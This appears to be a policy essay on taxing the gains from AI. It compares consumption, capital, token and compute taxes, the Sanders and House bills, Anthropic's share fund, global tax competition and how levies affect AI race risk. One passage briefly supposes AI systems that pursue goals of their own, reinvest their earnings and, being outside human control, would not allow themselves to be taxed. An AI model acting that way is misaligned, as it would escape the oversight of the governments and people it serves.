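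A cash-flow tax solves this in theory. The government pays half of every investment at the start and takes half of whatever comes back. The investors then put in 50 and receive 75, the same 50 percent return as without the tax, and the government gains 25. But the government has to help fund the nine failures as well as tax the winner, which Korinek and Lockwood consider hard to put into practice. The same problem affects any tax on frontier labs, because part of their value is rent and part rewards investors for taking a risk.

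### Taxing what people spend

As long as people use most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax consumption. Under a 25 percent consumption tax, someone with $100 to spend gets $80 of goods and pays $20 in tax. A 20 percent tax on $100 of wages would also leave $80. In general, a consumption tax at rate *t* takes the share *t*/(1 + *t*) of what people have to spend. Unlike a wage tax, it also falls on wealth people had before the tax began, because they pay the tax when they spend that wealth. A 25 percent consumption tax is equivalent to a 20 percent wage tax plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth.

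A constant consumption tax does not penalize saving, because it takes the same fifth of people's money whether they spend it now or in 30 years. A 40 percent tax on investment income would cut a 5 percent return to 3 percent. That would lower what savings can buy by 2 percent after one year and by 44 percent after 30, which would encourage people to spend sooner and invest less. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, replacing a tax on investment income with a higher consumption tax leaves nobody worse off. The proof assumes that everyone can borrow freely and that people's relative earning power never changes. Both assumptions are doubtful if AI destroys some careers and spares others.

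Governments can't normally raise taxes very far because people would work less, but that limit disappears if nobody works. Suppose one person owns everything and can buy 100 units of goods, another owns nothing, and the government splits the revenue from a consumption tax equally between them. A 25 percent tax leaves the owner with 90 units and the other person with 10, while a 400 percent tax leaves them with 60 and 40. In the model, a high enough rate could make consumption almost equal without discouraging investment.

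In practice, people would buy on the black market or do work themselves instead of paying for it, for instance by washing dishes by hand rather than buying a dishwasher. The damage from such distortions tends to rise with the square of the tax rate, so tripling the rate makes it nine times as large. Korinek and Lockwood would respond partly by taxing some goods more heavily, such as digital services, which are easy to monitor. If the consumption tax still could not go high enough, they would add some tax on normal returns, because the first few percentage points of such a tax reduce inequality while slowing growth very little.

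They calculate that a consumption tax of 37.5 percent could replace every American tax and fund today's government. That rate is high but not extreme. Weinzierl doubts that a move toward consumption taxes would be very disruptive. Most rich countries already have them, and the American income tax exempts so many forms of saving that for most households it resembles a consumption tax.

Critics call consumption taxes regressive because poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do. Korinek and Lockwood answer that a government could tax each household's income minus its savings, at rates that rise with that amount, and use the revenue for programs that reduce inequality. In the two-person example, even a flat tax helped the person with nothing, because both received the same payment.

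### When AI reinvests what it earns

A consumption tax collects nothing from income that goes into investment. Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later economy in which AI systems produce most of the output and reinvest most of their earnings in more data centers and power plants. This could happen because the systems pursue goals of their own, or because a few owners already have everything they want to buy. The government would then have to tax the AI's capital, including the normal return.

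Taxing an AI's capital is like harvesting from a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of one model, the best yearly tax rate is 1 − β, where β is how much people value consumption a year from now relative to consumption today. A common estimate for β is 0.96, which gives a tax of 4 percent of the AI's capital. This rate does not depend on how productive the AI is or what goals it pursues.

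Suppose that AI capital of 100 would grow to 120 in a year without the tax. A 4 percent tax yields 4.8, nearly a quarter of the growth, and leaves 115.2. If people are less willing to accept little now for much more later, the best rate in the model rises to about 11 percent. That yields 13.2 in the first year, but the capital grows by only 6.8 percent a year instead of 15.2. After about 13 years, the lower tax brings in more money each year.

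Weinzierl doubts that a government could collect such a tax from AI that people did not control, because the AI would have no reason to allow it. If people were still in charge, he would worry less than Korinek and Lockwood do, since most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits. He is probably right on both points, which makes the harvesting model most useful for companies that people still own and governments can still tax, but that reinvest nearly everything. Today's corporate taxes would work poorly on such companies because companies can deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, which exempts most of the normal return and can even turn the tax into a subsidy.

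### Tokens, chips, robots and land

Politicians usually propose taxing something more visible, such as chips, robots or tokens (the small units of text that language models read and write). The last column of the table is partly a matter of judgment, because companies can pass some of a tax on to their customers.

| Tax | What it falls on | What it discourages | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
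| Token tax on consumers | AI output that households buy | Using AI at home | Households that use AI |
| Token tax on everyone | Business use of AI as well | Using AI to produce other things | Buyers of those things and owners of AI companies |
| Compute tax | Chips and data centers | Building data centers | Their owners at first, AI users later |
| Robot tax | Owning or running robots | Automation | Robot owners at first, their customers later |
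| Energy tax | Electricity | Running data centers and other heavy users | Everyone who uses electricity |
| Land tax | Land without its buildings | Almost nothing | Whoever owns the land when the tax begins |
| Tax on rents | Profit above the normal return | Nothing, if the government measures rent correctly | Shareholders |
| Wealth tax | All wealth, every year | Saving and investment | Wealthy owners |

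Korinek and Lockwood accept a token tax if only final users pay it. It would then be an ordinary consumption tax, which governments could collect through existing sales taxes. If businesses paid it too, the tax would build up along the supply chain. For example, if a software company bought tokens to build an AI service and sold that service to a second company that resold it, the government would tax much of the same work at each step. Taxes on AI subscriptions or robot cleaning services raise the same problem, and taxing only final users would solve it there too.

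Taxes on compute and robots discourage investment directly, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly reserve them for an economy in which AI reinvests nearly everything. They liken a compute tax today to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek sits unpaid on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which would have to pay such a tax, though he and Lockwood state that the company had no input into their analysis. While chips are scarce, some of a compute tax would probably come out of the profits of chipmakers such as Nvidia, which might have to lower their prices. A government could also tax the extra profits from scarcity directly, without making data centers less attractive to build.

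Robot taxes are also meant to discourage companies from replacing workers with machines. Bill Gates argued that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz found that when redistribution is costly, a government can gain by taxing technology that replaces workers, because developers then have more reason to build tools that help workers instead. Such a tax stops working once labor has lost most of its value.

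Taxes on land, radio spectrum and satellite orbits are attractive because they do not reduce the supply of what is taxed. But natural resources account for only about 5 percent of income, so even a tax that took all of that income would raise about a fifth of what American taxes raise now. The supply of mineral deposits and unique datasets may be less fixed than it looks, because companies might stop searching for new deposits or collecting new data if governments taxed them heavily.

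Growiec and colleagues see advantages in taxing energy, since AI cannot run without it and electricity meters already measure its use. The tax would also encourage companies to design more efficient chips and models, though greater efficiency would reduce the revenue.

A wealth tax falls more heavily on normal returns than on rents. At 2 percent a year, it takes 40 percent of the income from an asset that earns 5 percent, but only 10 percent of the income from one that earns 20 percent. Economists who want to tax rents and spare ordinary investment would therefore prefer almost any other tax on capital.

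As an alternative to taxes, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would have governments cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Growiec and colleagues point out that this works much like a tax on capital plus a basic income, but is harder to evade because companies pay before they build.

### The case for taxing capital

Growiec and colleagues rank capital taxes above consumption taxes. They expect the owners of hardware to end up with almost all income, so a tax on hardware would fall where income is most concentrated. A consumption tax also takes money from wages and basic income payments, so it reduces inequality less. They consider token taxes the weakest option. These could reduce inequality at first, because few people own AI companies, but would raise little if the income from AI models shrank as the paper forecasts.

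The two papers disagree mainly because they judge taxes by different standards. Korinek and Lockwood ask which taxes make people best off over time, in a model where people save less if the return on saving falls. Growiec and colleagues ask which taxes make incomes least unequal, and do not model how much a capital tax would reduce saving. Their analysis therefore leaves out a drawback of capital taxes that Korinek and Lockwood include. Growiec's team does not claim to show that capital taxes would make people better off overall.

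The practical disagreement is about wealth that its owners do not spend. Suppose an AI investor earns $1 billion in a year and buys $10 million of goods. A 25 percent consumption tax collects $2.5 million, or 0.25 percent of the investor's income. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government loses nothing by waiting, because it taxes the rest, and any returns on it, when the investor or the heirs spend it. If they never spend it, the government never collects that tax, and the economy starts to resemble the one in which Korinek and Lockwood would tax capital.

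Frontier labs already reinvest heavily. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's reading of the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 200 times its cash flow in the first half of 2026. Much of this kind of spending still becomes income for people who build data centers and make chips, and a consumption tax reaches them when they spend it. If machines did that work too, the argument for taxing capital would be much stronger.

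Weinzierl argues that taxes also help make an economic system legitimate to the people who live under it, which is a reason to tax capital that does not depend on either model. If the owners of AI become enormously rich, the legitimacy gained by taxing them could outweigh the lost investment. Nobody has measured that benefit, but most countries do tax capital despite the standard theory, so voters may already believe it exists.

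### Paying people in cash or in shares

A government that raised this money could pay a universal basic income, the same regular amount for everyone without conditions. It could instead create universal basic capital, which gives everyone an equal right to part of the income from capital. Growiec and colleagues describe one proposal in which large companies would give part of their stock to a public fund, and every citizen would hold an equal share in it.

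A fixed basic income falls behind average income in a fast-growing economy. If it starts at 10 percent of average income and the average grows by 10 percent a year, it is worth only 1.5 percent of the average after 20 years. The law could make the payment rise with income from capital, but Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby against that. Payments from universal basic capital rise automatically. The drawback is that people could not be allowed to sell their shares, even when they urgently needed money, because ownership would soon become concentrated again.

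Basic income trials have generally found little reduction in work and some improvement in well-being. But no country has made such a program permanent, and a trial in a society where most people work can't show what would happen in one where hardly anyone does. Weinzierl suspects that a large basic income would do little to help people through such a change, and would rather subsidize work, including tasks that pay nothing today but give people a sense of purpose. Korinek and Lockwood would attach a work condition only if work brings benefits that people overlook, such as social contact or a structured day. If many people underestimate how much they would miss their jobs, the two positions are similar.

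Korinek and Lockwood also recommend that governments prepare early by holding shares in AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The fund would insure against lost revenue from wage taxes, since it would earn little if AI stalled but a great deal if AI replaced most workers. But a fund that pays market prices can't expect to do better than other investors, and the government has to find the money first. If companies have to hand over the shares for nothing, existing shareholders bear the cost.

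### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed such a transfer in June 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, paid in stock, that would give a public fund half of each AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. A company with other businesses would have to separate its AI operations so that the tax fell only on those. The president would appoint a seven-member board to run the fund, with the Senate's approval. The fund could never sell its shares, but Congress could spend 5 percent of their average value each year on payments to the public and on needs such as housing, education and health care.

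Sanders estimates that the payments would start at about $1,000 a person. Paying roughly 340 million Americans that amount would cost $340 billion a year. At 5 percent, the fund would need $6.8 trillion of stock, so the companies would have to be worth $13.6 trillion, more than eight times Anthropic's value in late 2026.

Raising the cash is a bigger problem. The fund can't sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, though he acknowledges that many AI companies are not profitable. Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion at the end of November, so an annual payout of 5 percent on the public's half would be $40 billion. According to thezvi, Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion.

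Investors are likely to object that a government which takes half of a company once may do it again. Korinek and Lockwood explain why economists take this objection seriously. A surprise tax on existing wealth does less damage than a yearly tax on capital because it can't undo investments people have already made. But this is true only if everyone believes the tax will never return. The bill promises a single levy, but that promise does not bind a later Congress.

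Sanders defends the bill largely as a way to gain control. The public's voting shares would let the board block decisions that could destroy many jobs. He argues that nobody now holds the companies accountable for those decisions. But a president who wanted to beat China whatever the consequences could appoint a board that would use the same votes to speed up development.

Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 has to start again in the new Congress. The general idea has wider support. Trump said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake.

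### The House token tax

Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced a more modest bill in the summer of 2026. Osmonbekov reports that it would make major AI companies pay the greater of 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and some dealings with affiliated companies. These rates would apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less and would increase as unemployment rises above that level. The revenue would fund new jobs in areas such as construction, child care and care for the elderly.

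The token part would matter only for companies whose tokens are worth more than one and a half times their taxable revenue, which might include a company that gives away much of its output. For other companies, the bill is a small tax on sales. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so at the starting rate it would pay about $2 billion a year, or $6 for each American.

If the tax covers sales to businesses, it makes other goods more expensive to produce, which Korinek and Lockwood warn against. The tax would also rise in any recession, even one unrelated to AI. Its supporters can answer that the starting rates are too low to do much harm, and that Congress would not have to agree in advance on how many jobs AI will destroy. But unemployment is a poor measure of that, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and does not rise when people keep their jobs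 at lower pay.

Other proposals in Congress target data centers. Senator Ron Wyden wants to change how the government taxes them and add an excise tax, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a tax on AI companies based partly on the energy their data centers use. Both plans would spend some or all of the money on workers. They are closer to the compute and energy taxes in the table, so they would discourage data center construction more than a tax on consumers would.

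### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic set up a fund before any law required one. On October 18, 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it announced that it would give 5 percent of its stock to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026) reported a month later that the company had contributed the shares, about 847 million. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, values them at roughly $80 billion.

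The News' *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that the board may add another 2 percent of the shares to the fund for every 50 percent rise in the company's value. This resembles a windfall clause, except that the board can choose not to contribute. The first threshold is $124.50 a share, compared with the $83 at which Anthropic first sold its stock to the public. If the stock reached that threshold and the number of shares stayed the same, the company would have gained about $700 billion in value. The extra 2 percent would be worth about $42 billion, or 6 percent of the gain.

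According to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), Anthropic might use the fund for large donations to charities or for "direct distributions to specific populations". The company cites effects on the job market as one reason bolder measures may be necessary. Its co-founders have also promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth, and it matches employees' gifts of stock. Anthropic says these commitments and the fund together dedicate about 20 percent of its shares to the public good.

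An objection to the fund is that Anthropic keeps control of the money. Anthropic wholly owns the fund and, three days after the announcement, had not disclosed who would oversee it or benefit from it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). A draft of the company's prospectus gave its seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

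Anthropic defends this control by saying it lets the founders put the company's mission ahead of investors who might prefer to keep the money. The fund's rules also bar it from paying for lobbying or political campaigns. The fund already holds $80 billion of stock, while neither bill has raised any money. However, its first announced commitment is $200 million, or 0.25 percent of its value, to study how AI affects workers.

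Much of the other money may never reach people who lose their wages. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that employees' donations will probably go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. Those may be excellent causes, but donating to them would not replace lost wages. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, split equally among all Americans, each would receive about $12 a year. People in other countries would receive money only if Anthropic chose to include them, which would make each payment smaller.

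## How competition between states limits redistribution, and how redistribution changes the race

A government that wants to tax the gains from AI has to consider other governments' tax rates. Most researchers and customers stay where they are, but data centers, profits and patents can move to a country with lower taxes. Taxes can also change the race, because labs compete partly for profits they expect to keep.

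### How countries undercut each other

Suppose two countries each have taxable profits of 100 and tax them at 50 percent. For each percentage point that one country's rate is below the other's, 3.3 of profit moves to it from the other country. If the first country cuts its rate to 40 percent, its profits rise to 133 and its revenue rises from 50 to 53, while the second country's revenue falls to 33.5. The second country can recover some of that revenue by cutting its own rate to 35 percent, but then the first gains by cutting again. The cuts stop at about 30 percent (1/3.3), where each country collects 30 instead of 50. If twice as much profit moved for each point of difference, the cuts would stop at 15 percent.

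The 3.3 percent figure comes from *Taxation and Foreign Direct Investment* (2003), in which Ruud de Mooij and Sjef Ederveen compared 25 studies and found that a one-point cut in a country's tax rate raised foreign investment there by an average of 3.3 percent. Foreign investment moves more easily than most business, so the example probably exaggerates the pressure on a whole tax system.

Companies can also move profits on paper. In a 2020 review, Sebastian Beer, de Mooij and Li Liu found that a one-point difference in tax rates changes the profits companies report in a country by about 1 percent, and by more in recent data. Tax havens' rates are often 20 points lower, so the total effect can be large. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023) that multinationals shifted 36 percent of their foreign profits to havens in 2015. Ireland's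 GDP rose by about a quarter that year, mainly because a few multinationals moved patents and similar assets there.

Much of a frontier lab's value lies in software and model weights, which a company can assign to a subsidiary almost anywhere. Governments already compete for such assets. China taxes qualifying high-tech companies at 15 percent instead of 25. The United States charges about 14 percent, instead of its usual 21, on some of the income that companies earn abroad from patents and software held in the country.

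### Tax breaks for data centers

Virginia, which has more data centers than any other American state, exempts their equipment from sales tax. In 2019 the state legislature's audit commission estimated that 90 percent of the investment by companies using the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. The exemption cost Virginia about $928 million in fiscal year 2023.

More than 30 states now offer something similar, so the states' tax breaks partly cancel out. These tax breaks influence which state gets a data center much more than how many the country builds. A federal tax break can affect the national total. The tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of servers in the year they buy them, which makes data centers cheaper to build anywhere in the United States. But while chips are scarce, some of that subsidy goes into higher chip prices.

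### The global minimum tax in late 2026

Countries can stop undercutting each other by agreeing on a minimum tax rate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, arranged such an agreement in 2021. It sets a minimum rate of 15 percent on the profits that a large multinational makes in each country. If a company pays less than that in a country, that country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can. More than 60 countries had put the minimum tax into effect by August 2026, according to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

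American multinationals are now exempt from parts of the minimum tax. In 2025 Congress considered an extra tax on investors from countries whose taxes it saw as unfair, but dropped the idea after the G7 countries agreed to the exemption in June. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the official reason for the exemption was that American law already taxed the companies' domestic and foreign profits heavily enough. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption on January 5, 2026, and it covers fiscal years that begin in 2026 or later, according to EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement* (2026). The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) notes that no other country had the same status at that date.

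The exemption removes the second and third ways of collecting the tax. American companies still owe any top-up that a foreign country charges on profits made there, and the accounting firm Grant Thornton warns that the full rules still apply to them for 2024 and 2025. But if Congress cut taxes on profits that OpenAI or Google make in the United States, other countries could no longer collect the difference. The minimum tax would therefore not stop the United States from using low taxes at home to help its labs.

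The OECD's wider group issued new guidance on the tax in September 2026 and planned more before the end of the year, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR* (2026). The group is also preparing reviews in which countries check each other's laws.

The 15 percent tax is weakest on physical investment, because it exempts part of the return on payroll, buildings and equipment. For equipment, the exempt amount is 7.4 percent of its value in 2026 and falls to 5 percent by 2033. Suppose a data center worth $10 billion earns $1 billion a year in a country without a corporate tax, and ignore its small payroll. In 2026, $740 million of the profit is exempt, and the tax on the rest is $39 million, or 3.9 percent of the total profit. With the 2033 allowance, the tax would be $75 million, or 7.5 percent.

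The January agreement also protects some tax breaks tied to real investment. Mondaq describes one version that caps these breaks at 1 percent of the value of a company's equipment and buildings in the country, or $100 million a year for this data center. If Growiec and colleagues are right about who will end up with most income, the minimum tax is least effective at taxing chips and robots, the kind of capital that will matter most.

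### Taxing sales instead of profits

The minimum tax also does little for countries that buy AI from abroad, because it depends on where a company books its profits, not where its customers live. Another part of the 2021 agreement would have given customers' countries more of the tax, but it has not taken effect. Some governments acted alone by taxing the local revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. France introduced a 3 percent digital services tax in 2019, and Britain introduced a 2 percent tax in 2020. These governments would have to extend their taxes to cover most sales of AI models.

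Such a tax could recover some of the income that goes abroad. In the earlier example of a country that triples its output by renting foreign AI, the foreign owners received 144. A 15 percent tax on that income would bring in 21.6 if the owners didn't raise their prices. That is less than a quarter of the 96 the country lost because foreigners owned more of its capital.

The United States regards digital services taxes as discrimination against its companies. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3 percent tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. In August he threatened to impose tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries that kept such taxes. A country that depends on those chips to run AI would have to weigh the revenue from taxing AI against its access to the chips.

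Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that countries have asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy. Governments are also negotiating a tax convention at the United Nations, though the United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns for the convention, tracks the negotiations in *UN tax convention* (2025). In *The future of US international corporate tax reform*, Clausing (2026) proposes strengthening American corporate taxes in a way that fits better with joint action by other countries.

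### Capital that can go anywhere

Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would make capital much harder for a single country to tax. They still favor taxing it heavily, at rates that rise with wealth, because they see hardly any other way to limit inequality.

A factory rarely moves, but its owner can build the next one elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new earnings into the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, the investor would have twice as much capital in the second country as in the first after about eight years. At 100 percent, this would take about seven months. It would happen even sooner with equipment that becomes obsolete quickly, because the owner has to replace it anyway and can put the replacement in the other country.

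A shortage of skilled workers also limits where companies can invest today. Robot factories would need no local workers, so owners could put them in almost any country, and perhaps eventually in international waters or in space, where no government collects taxes. In the two-country example, if capital became ten times as mobile, the countries would stop cutting their tax rates at 3 percent instead of 30.

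Trammell and Patel therefore want an international agreement, but they expect such an agreement to become harder to enforce. Large countries can punish a tax haven today because its economy is small. With full automation, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten anyone who tried to punish it. They hope that AI will help governments monitor each other and keep their promises, but they call this hope tenuous.

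Albrecht objects that an agreement would stop capital from moving abroad but would not make people save. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 percent after tax. If every country taxes investment income at 20 percent, an investment has to earn 5 percent before tax. Nobody builds a machine that would earn 4.5 percent, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall. Albrecht adds that the easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the stock of machines shrinks when governments tax it.

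His argument is strongest during the transition, while many people still live on wages. Once labor's share of income is close to zero, the tax can take little from workers, and the harm is mainly slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept. He also assumes that savers will refuse any lower return. People who own more than they could ever spend might save nearly as much after the tax, and they would then bear most of the tax themselves.

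Albrecht points out that governments could still tax consumption or land. A consumption tax needs less international agreement, since most people would rather pay it than move abroad. Trammell and Patel reply that the rich will put off spending if they expect a later government to lower the rate, and that the tax would leave ownership as concentrated as before. Growiec and colleagues mention that a country could spread ownership through a public fund and base what each company owes on its sales in that country, so that moving a factory or a patent abroad would not reduce the contribution.

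### Taxes that change the speed of the race

In Gan's model, a lab's incentive to race depends on the prize as a share of everything the labs could win. If three labs each have an existing business worth *B* and compete for a prize of 3*B*, that share is 3/(3 + 3), or one half. Gan doesn't discuss taxes, but his formula suggests that a tax taking the same fraction of the prize and of the existing businesses would leave the share at one half, so no lab would change its speed. The Sanders bill, which would take half of each company's stock, is roughly such a tax.

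A levy on the winner's prize alone has a different effect because it lowers the prize share. If the levy takes two thirds of the prize, the prize falls from 3*B* to *B*, and the prize share falls to 1/(1 + 3), or one quarter. The table combines Gan's reported results for different prize shares and research shares with the formula for the length of the takeoff period.

| Change to the winner's prize | Prize share | Research share of compute | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
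|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripled | 0.75 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Cut by about a third | 0.41 | 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| Cut by two thirds | 0.25 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Removed completely | 0 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

These results, like the rest of Gan's, are illustrations. The first row shows how a government could speed up the race, for instance by promising the winner enormous contracts.

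A badly aimed tax could also speed labs up. If a government took half the value of the existing businesses but none of the prize, the prize share would rise to two thirds and the labs would put all the compute they could into research. Tax competition might produce a milder version of this, because data centers and local customers are fairly easy to tax, while the winner's extra profits would come largely from software that it could assign to a tax haven.

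Gan's model leaves out labs' research costs, but the effect of a tax also depends on whether labs can deduct them. In the earlier example of two rivals racing for a prize of 100, the average wait was 6.5 years. A 50 percent tax on the prize would lengthen it to 12.2 years if the rivals could not deduct their costs. If the government also bore half the costs through deductions, the wait would stay at 6.5 years. American labs can deduct domestic research spending immediately, so the ordinary corporate tax probably does little to slow a lab with enough income to use the deductions.

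### The windfall clause

Labs themselves could also shrink the prize by signing a windfall clause, a promise to give away much of any enormous profit. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the clause in 2020, mainly to spread the gains. In 2021, Bova and colleagues added it to Armstrong and colleagues' model to see how it would affect safety.

Suppose the winner gives away a share τ of its profits. Let *d* measure how bad it is for a developer to see the money go to good causes instead of keeping it, on the same scale as enmity (*e*), where 1 is as bad as a disaster. The developers then behave as if their enmity were

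*e*(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

If *d* is below 1, the clause lowers this effective enmity, because everyone benefits somewhat from the donated money whoever wins. The table applies the model to two developers with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, assuming *d* is 0.3.

| Share of profits pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 | Average risk of disaster |
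|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 20% | 67% |
| 6% | 0.96 | 21% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 34% | 47% |
| 80% | 0.26 | 76% | 24% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Small pledges reduce the risk only slightly. Anthropic's optional contributions to its fund would equal about 6 percent of the company's gain in value at the first threshold. In this example, a pledge of that size lowers the risk by only two points, even if the rival makes the same pledge.

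Developers often gain by signing. With a lead of 0.2 and no clause, the leader has a 20 percent chance of avoiding disaster and keeping its profits, so the race is worth 0.2 to it. A pledge of 85 percent is enough to make the leader completely safe, and the race is then worth 0.74 to it, although it keeps only 15 percent of its profits. Bova and colleagues find that developers are more often willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. Before they know who is ahead, the two developers in the table would pledge everything if *d* was below 0.83. In a milder race, with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread over a range twice as wide, the limit is about 0.4.

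The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, because otherwise a competitor that didn't sign could keep its full prize while the others gave theirs away. A leader so far ahead that it is already completely safe gains nothing by signing. The developers also have to believe that the winner will pay, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

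What the money pays for also matters. If *d* is 1, the donations are worthless to the developers and the clause does not change their behavior. In Gan's model, by contrast, how the government spends a levy on the prize makes no difference. The models differ because Gan's labs keep a valuable business if they lose, so they have something to protect even if the prize is worth nothing to them. In Armstrong and colleagues' race with an enmity of 1, the loser has nothing except its share of the donated money.

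### Whether governments would slow down too

A domestic tax doesn't reduce the national power that a government races for. If OpenAI wins and Congress takes two thirds of its prize, the money stays in the United States and the American military can still use the AI. The tax also gives the government a larger financial stake in an American victory. The government might respond by helping its labs with cheap electricity or military contracts, which would restore some of the prize the tax removed.

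Sharing benefits between countries could also reduce the government's prize. Suppose the equal countries in Roussel and colleagues' model agreed to share enough to halve the winner's advantage, from 1 to 0.5. By the same formulas, both could then hold back if *C*, the harm from losing control of AI, was above 0.3 instead of 1.6, and holding back would be the only stable outcome if *C* was above 3.9 instead of 8.9.

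Income and medical discoveries are fairly easy to share, but military superiority is not. A government racing mainly for security would therefore still stand to lose most of what it was racing for, however generous the promised payments. It would also have to trust a rival that had just become much stronger to pay, since no court could force it to. Bova and colleagues leave the use of a windfall clause across borders to future research.

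Countries could make such a promise more believable before the race ended, for example by letting each other's public funds own shares in their leading labs. Both countries would then profit whoever won. But the host country could still seize the shares later, and the US government would be unlikely to let the Chinese state own a large part of an American lab.

### Would taxing labs help a rival?

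Opponents of taxing AI companies can argue that a country which slows its own labs gives the lead to its competitor. In the table, a levy that takes a third of the prize lengthens the takeoff period by about four months, and one that takes two thirds lengthens it by eleven. China is about three to nine months behind, and in Gan's model a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. A levy of one third would use up part of the American lead, and a levy of two thirds could use up nearly all of it. The objection is serious when only one country imposes the levy and the levy is large enough to reduce the danger from AI much.

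The argument that competition limits redistribution is weaker against taxes that don't target the prize for winning the race. A consumption tax applies equally to Chinese and American models sold in the United States and normally exempts exports, so it would not put American labs at a disadvantage at home or abroad. In Gan's model, an equal tax on all of a lab's value does not change its incentive to race.

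Such a tax might still discourage investors, as Korinek and Lockwood warn, and so leave labs with less money. Gan's model does not include this effect. According to the arrival formula, a tax that reduced American labs' compute by a tenth would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to 18.6. The delay would be much longer if the tax reduced the growth of compute year after year. But the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China, so it would be unlikely to lose its lead because of a moderate tax.

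If both countries taxed the prize equally, both would slow down and neither would gain on the other. They would still have to check on each other's subsidies, because a government could collect the tax openly and return the money to its labs through cheap electricity or military contracts.
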